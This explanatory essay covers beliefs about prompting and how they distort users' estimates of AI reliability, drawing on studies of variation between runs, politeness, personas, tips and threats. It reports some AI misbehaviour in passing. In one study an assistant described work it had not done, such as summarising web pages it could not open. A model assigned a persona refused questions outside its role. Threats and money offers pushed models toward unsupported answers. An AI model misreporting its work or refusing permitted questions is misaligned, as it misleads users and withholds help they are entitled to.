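# How beliefs about prompting distort people's estimates of how reliable AI models are

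## What reliability means, and what a folk theory is

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text or code in response to a prompt, the text a user gives them. They are sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer often looks just like a right one. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that unreliability was the most common concern about AI in a global study of more than 80,000 people by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

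People who regularly use AI models develop their own ideas about what makes a prompt work. They use these ideas to get better output, but also, usually without noticing, to explain why an output was good or bad and to predict what the model will do next time. Someone who credits a success to a well-made prompt will expect the next well-made prompt to succeed too, even if the wording made no difference the first time.

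### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this process. If one word has a 60% chance and another has 40%, about four runs in ten will use the second word, and the rest of the text will build on it. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software should always pick the most likely token, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

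In practice, a model set to temperature zero often gives different answers to the same prompt. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

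He traced the differences to server traffic. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which is enough to change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. He then substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this variation hardly affects tokens whose probability is near 0 or 1, but matters for those between about 0.2 and 0.8.

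Two different outputs can both be correct. Queens is in New York City, so both of those continuations were right. A user needs to know how often the variation changes whether the answer is right, and the direct way to find out is a rerun, which means submitting the same prompt again.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is whether a model can do a task at all, which one success may show. Reliability is how often the model gives a correct or acceptable result over repeated attempts at a specified kind of task.

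If a model is right 70% of the time on some kind of task, a user who tries it once will probably see it succeed and learn almost nothing about how often it fails. A model that is right 95% of the time would probably have succeeded too, and one that is right 40% of the time could easily have done so. After one success, a user who began by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely should have a best guess of 67%, with a 95% range from about 16% to 99%.

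More attempts improve a user's estimate of reliability only if the user counts the failures. If a model has an independent 70% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts will almost certainly include at least one success, which shows that the model can do the task. But all ten will succeed less than 3% of the time, so one success doesn't show that the model does the task every time.

The assumption of independence matters because a model can reach a 70% success rate in two ways. It might have a 70% chance of solving each task, or it might always solve seven tasks in ten and never solve the other three. Rerunning the tasks exposes the first pattern but doesn't help with the second, where the model repeats its wrong answers.

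Real systems mix the two. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated runs of AI agents on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of runs, and it succeeded in all three runs on 61.2% of the tasks. If every run had had an independent 70% chance of success, it would have succeeded in all three on only about 35% of tasks, so the failures clearly clustered on particular tasks. Still, about one success in eight came on a task that the same agent failed at least once in three tries. An agent built on GPT-5 was less consistent. Over ten runs, it solved about 78% of tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. On the roughly 42% of tasks that it solved only some of the time, a single trial could have led a user to conclude either that the agent could do the task or that it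 couldn't.

Random token selection explains only part of the variation between runs. Setting the temperature to zero made two smaller models more consistent and a third less so. The agents also chose different strategies from run to run, and some instructions were ambiguous. When the researchers used the grading script to rewrite the instructions and spell out what counted as success, the GPT-5 agent's rate of succeeding in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. Wording can therefore matter a good deal, which is one reason not to dismiss people's beliefs about it.

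The word "reliability" has stricter uses than the one above. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reserve it for success on every run. Rabanser and colleagues use twelve measures of it, including a consistency score that equals (2*p* − 1)² for a task with success rate *p*. A task the model solves 70% of the time scores 0.16, one it solves half the time scores 0, and one it always fails scores 1, because the result never varies. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They found that overall reliability in their sense had improved only slightly while accuracy climbed, so a more capable model is not necessarily a steadier one. But the plain success rate is the natural comparison for a user's belief, because most users want to know how often the model will succeed.

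### Estimates, trust and reliance

A reliability estimate is a user's belief about how often the model will succeed at a kind of task. It can be a number, but for most people it is probably closer to a hunch that the model is good at spreadsheets and bad at dates.

Trust is different from reliability. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review covering autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as an action. Trust is the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

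People may also rely on a system without believing it is very reliable. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also use reliance to save time or cut their workload. A programmer who pastes in generated code without reading it may think it has a 60% chance of working and expect the tests to catch it if it doesn't. So researchers can't infer people's beliefs about reliability only from what they accept.

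People can rely on a system too much, accepting wrong outputs (overreliance), or too little, rejecting right ones (underreliance). Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground, and paper-mill operators refused to use automated controllers that could have helped them. Ibrahim and colleagues describe overreliance on language models by lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases.

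Three simple measures cover most of this:

- **Estimation error:** the user's reliability estimate minus the measured success rate. An estimate of 85% for a model that is right 70% of the time gives an error of +15 points. Calibration is good when this number is close to zero.
- **Overreliance rate:** the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts.
- **Underreliance rate:** the share of right outputs that the user rejects.

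The measures can give different results. Suppose three people judge the same ten answers, seven right and three wrong. Each person estimates the probability that each answer is right and accepts those above 50%.

| | Confidence in the seven right answers | Confidence in the three wrong answers | Average confidence | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
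| Ruth | 70% for each | 70% for each | 70% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 7 |
| Omar | 85% for each | 35% for each | 70% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 7 |
| Jan | 85% for four, 35% for three | 85% for each | 70% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 7 |

All three are exactly right on average, but they differ in how well they can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers call this ability discrimination. They usually measure it by taking every pair of one right and one wrong answer and counting how often the right one got the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Ruth knows how often the model errs but not which answers are wrong, so she scores 0.5, which is chance. Omar sorts the answers perfectly and scores 1.0. Jan scores about 0.29, which is worse than chance.

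Users seem to have trouble on both counts. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people in the United States questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all long since superseded. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal probabilities did. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

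The size of the overestimate may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A participant who had formed an impression of these models on easier questions would have looked overconfident for that reason alone. The effect of length is harder to explain this way.

Users could not sort right answers from wrong ones perfectly even if they could see the model's own confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts models' ability to tell their correct answers from their wrong ones at roughly 0.70 to 0.85 on the same scale for realistic factual questions. On the paper's figures, a model that withheld doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers too.

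### Folk theories, from thermostats to chatbots

The term "folk theory" developed in research on much simpler machines. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about their thermostats. Kempton called their ideas "folk" because a social group shares them and learns them from daily life and conversation, and "theory" because they apply to many similar situations, yield predictions and guide behavior.

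Kempton found two theories in the interviews. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. In the valve theory, the thermostat works like a gas pedal, and turning it up further makes the furnace put out more heat. From his own interviews and two small outside studies, Kempton guessed that between a quarter and a half of Americans held at least part of the valve theory.

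The valve theory is wrong about how the furnace works. The furnace runs at one speed, and a higher setting only makes it run longer. But the theory correctly predicts that higher settings burn more fuel, so people who hold it see the point of turning the heat down at night. One woman's husband, who held the more accurate feedback theory, had concluded that turning it down saved nothing because the furnace would have to work to warm everything up again. He understood how the thermostat worked but overlooked the heat that a warm house loses through its walls. The valve theory's main drawback was that it led people to keep adjusting the dial. In one New Jersey house, automatic records showed someone adjusting it at least hourly whenever the family was awake. Kempton could not interview that household, and admitted that a quarrel over the temperature would produce the same records.

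Psychologists were working on a related idea, the mental model, which is a person's internal picture of how a device works. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman watched experienced users of pocket calculators press CLEAR several times before each problem, whether or not the machine needed it. Some called the extra presses superstition but kept making them. Norman thought this was sensible enough. An extra press takes almost no effort, and one rule that works on every calculator saves remembering which machine needs what. But a person who always presses CLEAR three times never finds out whether one press would be enough.

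Researchers have studied folk theories of social media, whose workings users cannot see. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016) reports ten folk theories from interviews with 40 Facebook users about how the site chose the posts in their feeds. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), by DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, draws on interviews with 28 young users of Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. Most of the users' theories combined several sources of information, and some changed much more easily than others. DeVito and colleagues distinguish a mental model, which is precise enough to be something like a working blueprint, from a folk theory, which is a looser set of guiding beliefs about the whole system. People find a folk theory good enough if it helps them get what they want.

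Chatbots lend themselves to such theories. A thermostat has one dial, but a prompt can be anything, and Subramonyam, Pondoc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that users have no good way to form a picture of what a language model can and cannot do. In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) found that people in focus groups still formed theories of chatbots, drawing on the sound of terms like "machine learning", their own experiments, and analogies with familiar objects. They then based their strategies on these theories.

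Whether a false theory does harm depends on what a person uses it for. Someone who turns the thermostat to 85 degrees to heat the house faster will get a warm house, but not as soon as they expect. Similarly, a user who believes that some phrase makes a model more careful may lose nothing by typing it, but the belief can do harm if it leads them to skip checking the answer.

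## What people believe about good prompts, and where they learn it

Researchers have learned most of what they know about prompting beliefs by watching people use a chatbot and asking them to explain themselves. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, did this with 20 people recruited at King's College London. They all had experience with other chatbots or voice assistants but were new to Copilot, the Microsoft assistant they used in the study, which was built into the Edge browser and running on OpenAI's GPT-4. They thought aloud as they looked up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient, then planned a weekend trip with a museum and a restaurant. After each task, the interviewer asked why they thought Copilot had given that information and what it might have given instead.

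Almost every participant had a strategy for writing prompts, and the strategies often contradicted each other. Some participants described what they wanted in as much detail as possible, while others began with a broad question and refined it. Both groups believed that a more detailed prompt produces a more detailed answer. Others kept their prompts short, or split a task into several short prompts, because they believed Copilot would miss details in a long one. Some wrote to Copilot as they would to a person, because they thought it responded like one. Seymour and colleagues don't count how many people held each belief, and with only 20 participants, 17 of them women and most of them young, the counts wouldn't tell us much about users in general.

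There was more agreement that rewording a question would change the answer. Participants also commonly believed that asking the same question later would give the same answer, as long as Copilot's sources hadn't changed. Someone who believes both will attribute any difference between two answers to the wording or the sources, not to chance. A few participants did find the answers erratic, including one who had asked for somewhere to go and got "a random coffee shop in the middle of Belgium".

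These interviews are older than the paper, probably from around February 2024. Several participants listed Bard among the chatbots they had used, and Google renamed it Gemini that month. People who have since used chatbots every day for two years may have different theories.

### Four pictures of the model

Most of these beliefs make sense once we know what kind of thing the user takes the model to be. Users often picture it as one of four things: a search engine, a person, a program, or something that responds to special phrases. Many hold several of these pictures at once. Li and colleagues instead sorted the theories in their focus groups by subject, into ideas about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it works, ideas about what it is like, and expectations of what it should do. Picturing the model as a search engine, for example, gives a user beliefs about all three.

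Seymour's participants most commonly pictured Copilot as a search engine. They thought it ran a web search on their prompt and summarised what it found. They widely agreed that it chose results by popularity, which could mean Google's top results, the pages with the most clicks, the facts that appeared in the most sources, or the answers that earlier users had liked. They also carried over suspicions from web search, such as that a company might have paid for its link to appear.

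For this product, the picture was roughly right. Copilot does run a Bing search and pass the results to the model, and it displays messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while it works. The picture was less helpful for judging citations. Many participants treated the presence of a link as enough evidence for an answer and saw no need to open it. One participant, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, did open a link and found a training course on talking to people in distress that had "sage and thyme" in its web address.

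Experience with search engines also seems to affect how people write prompts. In *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a study of crowdworkers using a chat-based search tool, people who often used search engines refined their prompts carefully but seldom changed the structure. Frequent ChatGPT users changed their prompts more quickly and freely.

People who picture the model as a person give it background, as they would a colleague. One of Seymour's participants described using Copilot as "a conversation, like if there was a person in front of me". Many participants thought it best to tell Copilot as much as possible, but didn't think the same of web search. For *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, Okada (2024) collected chats between non-experts and a chatbot and found that users carried over many habits from human conversation. They asked the system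 who it was, checked that it could do something before asking it to, and often seemed to expect it to share knowledge it had no access to.

The words people use are weaker evidence of what they believe. In *Where Information Comes From*, a report by the news and technology research centre CNTI, interviewees talked about chatbots "thinking" and "reading", but CNTI attributes this to their lack of a clear vocabulary for what a chatbot does. People can use such words without meaning them literally, as when they say that their car doesn't want to start.

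Users who picture a model as a program expect it to do certain things every time, provided that the instruction is right, because programs have fixed features and follow rules. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, for mistaken beliefs about the assistant's features. The assistant was free, ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, and could only read and write text. It couldn't open a link, run code or remember an earlier session.

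O'Brien and colleagues had a language model screen 11,429 conversations about programming in Python, then checked the 754 it flagged. In 450 of those, or about 4% of all the conversations screened, the user's prompt assumed the assistant had a feature it lacked, for example by giving a web address and telling the assistant to fetch data from it. The share of users who hold such a belief could be higher, because most conversations would not reveal it, or lower, because some people may have been testing impossible requests to see what would happen.

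The assistant's replies were a poor guide to what it could do. It explicitly refused in only a minority of these conversations, and some replies described work it hadn't done and couldn't do. A user who received a made-up summary of a web page had good reason to keep believing that the assistant could read web pages.

Changes to a product can also make users' beliefs about its features true or false. In 2023, OpenAI gave GPT-4 a tool for running Python, at first only for paying subscribers who switched it on. A user who had always assumed that ChatGPT ran their code could therefore go from being wrong to being right without learning anything.

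The belief that more detail is always better also appeared among users of program synthesizers, older tools that write code to fit a user's specification. O'Brien and colleagues cite work by Jayagopal and colleagues in which these users tended to assume that more information would always improve the result.

Some users believe that certain phrases improve a model's answer beyond what the information in them would explain. One of Seymour's participants had learned from social media to tell ChatGPT to assume it was an expert on a paper's subject before asking it to read the paper. Some people believe that "please" also improves the answer.

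A shared prompt can be a page long. In October 2024, the X user @eigenrobot posted custom instructions for ChatGPT, which the software adds to every conversation. People bookmarked the post 7,700 times, rewrote the instructions to suit themselves and recommended them to each other as "the eigenprompt". Gunderson (2025) read the versions and the comments on them, and argues in *Don't worry about formalities* that such prompts are a kind of folklore, which people alter as they pass it around.

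Gunderson found folk theories in the prompt itself. One instruction is to return "!!!!" if a policy prevents a straight answer, which assumes that the model can tell when this happens and can signal it. Another is to be dismissive of irritating requests, which assumes that the model can be irritated. The prompt therefore combines two views of the model, as a program with a hidden switch and as a person with moods.

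The eigenprompt clearly changed the model's answers. When another user posted an answer written under it in February 2025, readers recognised the style at once, and one said they could smell it "from a mile out". But the prompt mostly changes the tone, which anyone can judge from one or two answers. The effect of a phrase meant to make the model right more often would show only over many attempts. Seeing a prompt change the tone may well make people more confident that such phrases improve accuracy, though Gunderson's study doesn't test this.

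### Where the beliefs come from

Seymour's participants had mostly developed their strategies by trial and error, changing their approach when a chatbot didn't give them what they wanted. Some had also picked up tips from friends and social media. Nobody mentioned guidance from the company that made the tool.

The classic account of novices' trial and error, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), dates from just before most people had used a chatbot. Participants with no expertise in AI used a tool for designing a chatbot on top of GPT-3, the family of models that preceded ChatGPT. The tool let them test a prompt systematically across several conversations, but they mostly tried things as they occurred to them and generalised from single results. They tended to conclude from one success or failure that the model could or couldn't do something, so they formed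 no estimate of how reliably it could do it.

They also instructed the model as they would a person. According to O'Brien and colleagues' summary of the study, the novices expected the model to understand a plain description of what they wanted, and when it failed, they blamed the model's limits rather than the prompt. Seymour's participants often blamed their own wording. The years of prompting advice between the two studies could explain the difference, but the tasks and models were different too, so it's hard to know.

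People would learn more from trial and error if they repeated their prompts. O'Brien and colleagues planned to look for users who were surprised to get different answers to the same prompt. They found no clear evidence of such surprise in an early sample of 500 conversations, because few users sent the same prompt twice. Some may have rerun a prompt in a new conversation, where the repeat would have been harder to spot. Still, the lack of repeats is consistent with a belief that the same prompt always gets the same answer. Someone who believes this has no reason to rerun a prompt, and so never sees the answers vary.

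Advice on prompting appeared on social media almost as soon as ChatGPT came out. For *Wayfinding through the AI wilderness*, Gupta and Shivers-McNair (2025) collected 32,000 Twitter posts about writing prompts from November 2022 to May 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first six months. People were sharing small lessons in prompting and debating what a prompt was, and market language was already shaping how they prompted.

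Journalists and experts pass on theories as well. In Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, an expert named Bos says that "please" helps because it marks what follows as a request. Bos also says that a polite prompt may steer the model towards more courteous, and so probably more credible, parts of the internet. Someone can hold this theory about statistics in the training data without thinking of the model as a person. In TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*, the journalist Becca Caddy says she removed the polite words from her prompts and thought the answers got worse. She knew which prompts were polite, so her expectations could have influenced her judgment.

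Vendors publish advice on prompting, but showing it to people may not be enough. Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, had 16 people without AI expertise use two GPT-4 assistants to get help with PowerPoint and Excel. One was a plain chatbot. The other drew on the software's documentation and, after each prompt, showed a ready-to-use rewrite and suggestions based on guidelines from OpenAI, Microsoft and others. The second assistant's answers were more accurate, but people didn't use it significantly differently or rate it significantly better. Most had trouble seeing how the text of a prompt related to the answer they got. With 16 participants, the study could have missed all but large differences.

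### How prompts changed between 2023 and 2025

Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, studied what people actually type rather than what they report in interviews. They compared 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. Two language models labelled the prompts, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels. The top two rows below show shares of requests to carry out a task, excluding simple questions. The other rows show shares of all requests.

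| | 2023 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt names the action it wants, such as "translate" | 62.9% | 48.0% |
| The same, counting only the first message of a conversation | 67.6% | 55.4% |
| Request is a fragment, or pasted material with no instruction | 8.2% | 16.7% |
| Request takes the form "Can you translate this?" | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Request includes "please", thanks or similar | 16.2% | 10.9% |

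By 2025, people were spelling out less. Someone who might once have written "translate this to English" could now write "to English", or paste in an essay without asking for edits. Part of the change comes from longer conversations, where a message like "try again" makes sense only because of what came before. But the second row shows a drop of 12 points even in opening messages.

Šekrst and Karlić infer that users have come to trust the model to work out what they mean. That's plausible, and would be sensible, since models did get better at this. But ChatGPT also gained many users in those two years, and the newcomers may simply write differently. The study can't rule this out because it compares two groups of users and doesn't follow anyone over time. Shared conversations may also be unusual, because people tend to share what went well or made them laugh.

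These figures are consistent with the view of some participants in Seymour's study that good prompts are detailed. An essay pasted in without instructions contains plenty of detail, but none of it is about the task.

The people who read and write the most about prompting may be moving toward longer and more explicit prompts while everyone else writes shorter ones. Šekrst and Karlić found the first trend in a small preliminary sample of prompts associated with r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum where people trade prompting techniques. If a larger sample confirms it, studies of advice on social media would be a poor guide to what ordinary users do.

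### How common each belief is

There seem to be no surveys that measure how many people hold each of these beliefs about prompts. The nearest thing is a survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research in August 2025, which asked what a chatbot does when someone puts a question to it. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) breaks down the answers:

| What the chatbot is doing | Share of adults |
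| --- | --- |
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, from patterns it has learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing the question to a human who writes the answer | 6% |

The database answer is close to the search-engine picture and the script answer is close to the program picture, so about two thirds of Americans may lean towards one of those pictures. Using chatbots doesn't appear to improve people's understanding much. Among regular users, 44% chose the database answer and 27% the word-guessing answer, almost the same as everyone else.

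The survey did not cover the other two pictures. It had an option for believing that a human is typing the replies, but that is different from treating a model like a person, and it had no option for special phrases. Respondents also had to choose from a list, and 42% had never used a chatbot, so some had probably never considered the question.

Other polls are related to this subject but don't measure it. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports that 49% of Americans who use language models think the models are smarter than they themselves are, but someone could think that of a very good search engine as easily as of an artificial person.

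Politeness is the one prompting habit that pollsters have measured repeatedly, and their results vary widely. YouGov surveyed more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries in mid-2025, and 43% said they regularly say "please" or "thank you", according to KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*. In a Talker Research poll of 2,000 American office workers, commissioned by a training company, 86% said they used such words, including 27% who said they always did. In Šekrst and Karlić's sample, only 10.9% of requests in 2025 contained anything polite. These figures can all be accurate, since a person can be polite regularly without being polite in every message, but people may also remember themselves as more polite than they are.

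Very little of this politeness seems to come from a belief that it improves responses. In a survey reported in TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, 82% of the Americans who were polite to AI said they did it because it was nice, and the other 18% said it was in case of an AI uprising. But one office worker in the Talker Research poll said that "please" makes a correct response more likely, even when the prompt isn't very good. It isn't known how many others would agree.

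## Which prompting beliefs hold up when tested

Researchers can easily test whether "please" makes a correct answer more likely by asking a model the same questions many times with and without the word, then comparing how often it is right. A group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School has tested several popular beliefs this way in a series called the Prompting Science Reports. Most of the phrases they tried had little effect on average accuracy, though some seemed to affect it a great deal on particular questions.

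### Asking each question 100 times

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from the summer of 2024, on GPQA Diamond. This benchmark has 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs in the relevant field get 65% right, and skilled outsiders with unlimited web access get 34%.

Many benchmark tests ask a model each question once. Meincke and colleagues asked each question 100 times with each of four prompts, which comes to 19,800 runs per prompt for each model. They used three thresholds for how many of the 100 answers must be right for the model to pass a question. The 100% threshold suits work where no error is tolerable, the 90% threshold suits work where people make occasional mistakes too, and the 51% threshold suits someone who will ask several times and take the majority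 answer. A model that gets a question right 60 times in 100 passes only at the 51% threshold.

The table shows roughly what share of the questions each model passed with the standard prompt. Each figure is the reported margin over guessing plus the 25% that a guesser would score.

| Right answers needed out of 100 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 30% | 30% |
| 90 | 36% | 33% |
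| 51 | 47% | 39% |

GPT-4o passed nearly half of the test or less than a third, depending on the threshold. Some computer scientists use a far more lenient measure of capability that counts a question as solved if at least one of the 100 answers is right.

Meincke and colleagues point out that at the 100% threshold neither model did significantly better than the 25% expected from random guessing. This comparison is too harsh, because someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never get the same four-option question right 100 times in a row. A model that does so on 30% of the questions is clearly doing better than chance. The 25% baseline fits only a guesser who picks one answer to each question and repeats it every time.

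The standard prompt told the model to reply in the form "The correct answer is ...". Removing that instruction lowered the share of questions answered correctly every time by about 9 points for GPT-4o and about 12 for GPT-4o mini. The share answered correctly at least 51% of the time did not change significantly for either model. The instruction seems to have made the models more consistent on questions they already tended to get right.

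### Politeness and rudeness

To test politeness, Meincke and colleagues began the prompt with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". The choice made little difference over the whole question set. Of the six comparisons (both models at all three thresholds), the only significant one was for GPT-4o mini at the 51% threshold, where it passed about 7 percentage points more of the questions with "please". GPT-4o passed 4 points more with "I order you", but that difference was not significant.

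The effect was much larger on some individual questions. On one, using "please" instead of "I order you" raised GPT-4o's success rate by 61 percentage points, and on another it lowered the rate by 63. The difference was at least 22 points on 20 of the 198 questions, with "please" doing better on ten and worse on ten. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and nothing about a question seemed to show in advance which wording would do better. A user who tried both on one question could easily learn a rule that fails on the next.

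With 100 runs per prompt, gaps of 60 points are far too big to be ordinary chance. But the researchers set the temperature to zero, and the variation that remains at that setting can come from server traffic. Runs sent at about the same time may be affected by the same traffic, so 100 runs may provide less evidence than 100 independent runs would.

Some evidence suggests that rude prompts get more accurate answers. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions, worded each in five tones, and ran every version ten times on GPT-4o. Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones, which used openings such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" But as Dobariya and Kumar note, Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that very rude prompts made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 less accurate.

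A four-point difference is two questions out of 50. It was statistically significant because GPT-4o's score hardly varied over the ten runs. This suggests that the gap would appear again on the same 50 questions, but it doesn't show whether rudeness would help on others.

The gap nearly disappeared when Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reran the same questions on GPT-4o in February 2026 for a follow-up paper. Very polite prompts got 82.2% and very rude ones got 82.6%. They attributed most of the variation between tones to noise.

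They also tried seven tones, from flattery to death threats, on four models with 570 questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) then used the same questions with new openings and an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives the worst and best tone for each model.

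| Model | May 2026 paper | July 2026 paper, with step-by-step reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% (threatening) to 81.3% (neutral) | 87.8% (neutral) to 89.0% (rude) |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.2% (threatening) to 82.4% (neutral) | 86.2% (polite) to 87.0% (very rude) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% (neutral) to 90.7% (threatening) | 87.7% (rude) to 90.1% (neutral) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% (flattering) to 73.0% (polite) | 85.3% (rude) to 88.2% (neutral) |

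A neutral tone was best for GPT-4o in the first test and worst in the second, and the reverse was true for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two largest spreads shrank from 11 and 12 points to 1 and 3. Reasoning before answering may make a model less sensitive to tone, but the openings also changed between tests, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the reasoning.

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, ran 1,446 questions ten times each in three tones on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Very rude prompts made the GPT and Llama models less accurate in some humanities subjects. When the researchers pooled the subjects, most of the differences were no longer significant.

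I don't see a general rule for or against a polite tone in these results. The models all date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not carry over to current models.

### Tips and threats

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". Other people promise the model money. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight such phrases against a plain prompt, including tips of a thousand dollars and a trillion dollars, a threat to report the model to HR and a threat to kick a puppy.

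The five models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini. Each answered the GPQA questions and 100 engineering questions from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, 25 times per prompt. Testing eight phrases on five models gave 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each benchmark. Five were statistically significant on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro, while chance alone would produce about two on each. Fourteen of those 15 involved the two Gemini models, and most of the effects were small.

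Two prompts were exceptions. One contained an email threatening to shut the model down, and the Gemini models' scores dropped because they sometimes responded to the email instead of the question. The other told the model that it desperately needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, which raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions by almost 10 points. No other model showed a comparable gain, so Meincke and colleagues treat it as a quirk of that model.

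Accuracy on single questions again varied widely, rising by up to 36 points and falling by up to 35. These swings are weaker evidence than those in the politeness test, because 25 trials leave much more room for chance. If a model gets a question right half the time whatever the prompt, two sets of 25 trials will still differ by 36 points or more about 1.5% of the time. With thousands of question-by-question comparisons, the researchers would probably have found some gaps this large even if the phrases had no effect.

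The effects may be partly predictable. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports that fixed emotional openings typically change average accuracy only a little, which agrees with the Wharton results. But the researchers also trained a system to choose an emotional framing for each question, and this gave more reliable gains than using no emotion or the same emotion every time. So a question's text may carry some information about which framing will help, though a person typing into a chatbot has no obvious way to use it.

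Multiple-choice tests can also miss a kind of harm, because they usually don't let the model say that it can't tell. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested how models label facts about people, such as their occupation, when the text doesn't contain enough evidence and the right label is "cannot determine". Offering money for a definite answer raised the share of unsupported occupation labels from 17.0% to 29.3%. Threatening to remove the model for low accuracy raised it to 25.7%, although a model trying to be accurate should have declined more often. On a question about gender, GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, declined to answer 67.7% of the time without the threat and 49.8% with it.

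### Expert personas

A persona is a role that the prompt assigns to the model, as in "you are a physics expert". People have good reason to believe in personas, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all recommended them in their guidance. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* summarises the fourth Prompting Science Report, which tested personas on six models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered the GPQA set and 300 similarly hard questions in subjects such as engineering and law, answering each question 25 times per prompt.

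Expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the main exception. Even matching the expert to the subject made little difference. Telling the model it was a toddler, however, lowered accuracy in four of the six models, and assigning it expertise in the wrong field sometimes did too. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes refused to answer because the question was outside its assigned expertise. In some cases it refused in more than 10 of the 25 attempts, according to Wharton's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton.

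This lopsided result makes sense because a model can leave out what it knows to imitate a toddler, but it can't add knowledge it lacks to imitate a physicist. A persona could still help if the model would otherwise fail to use something it knows, and perhaps this happened more with older models. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that people had expected personas to help a lot when language models first came out, but that "it matters less today".

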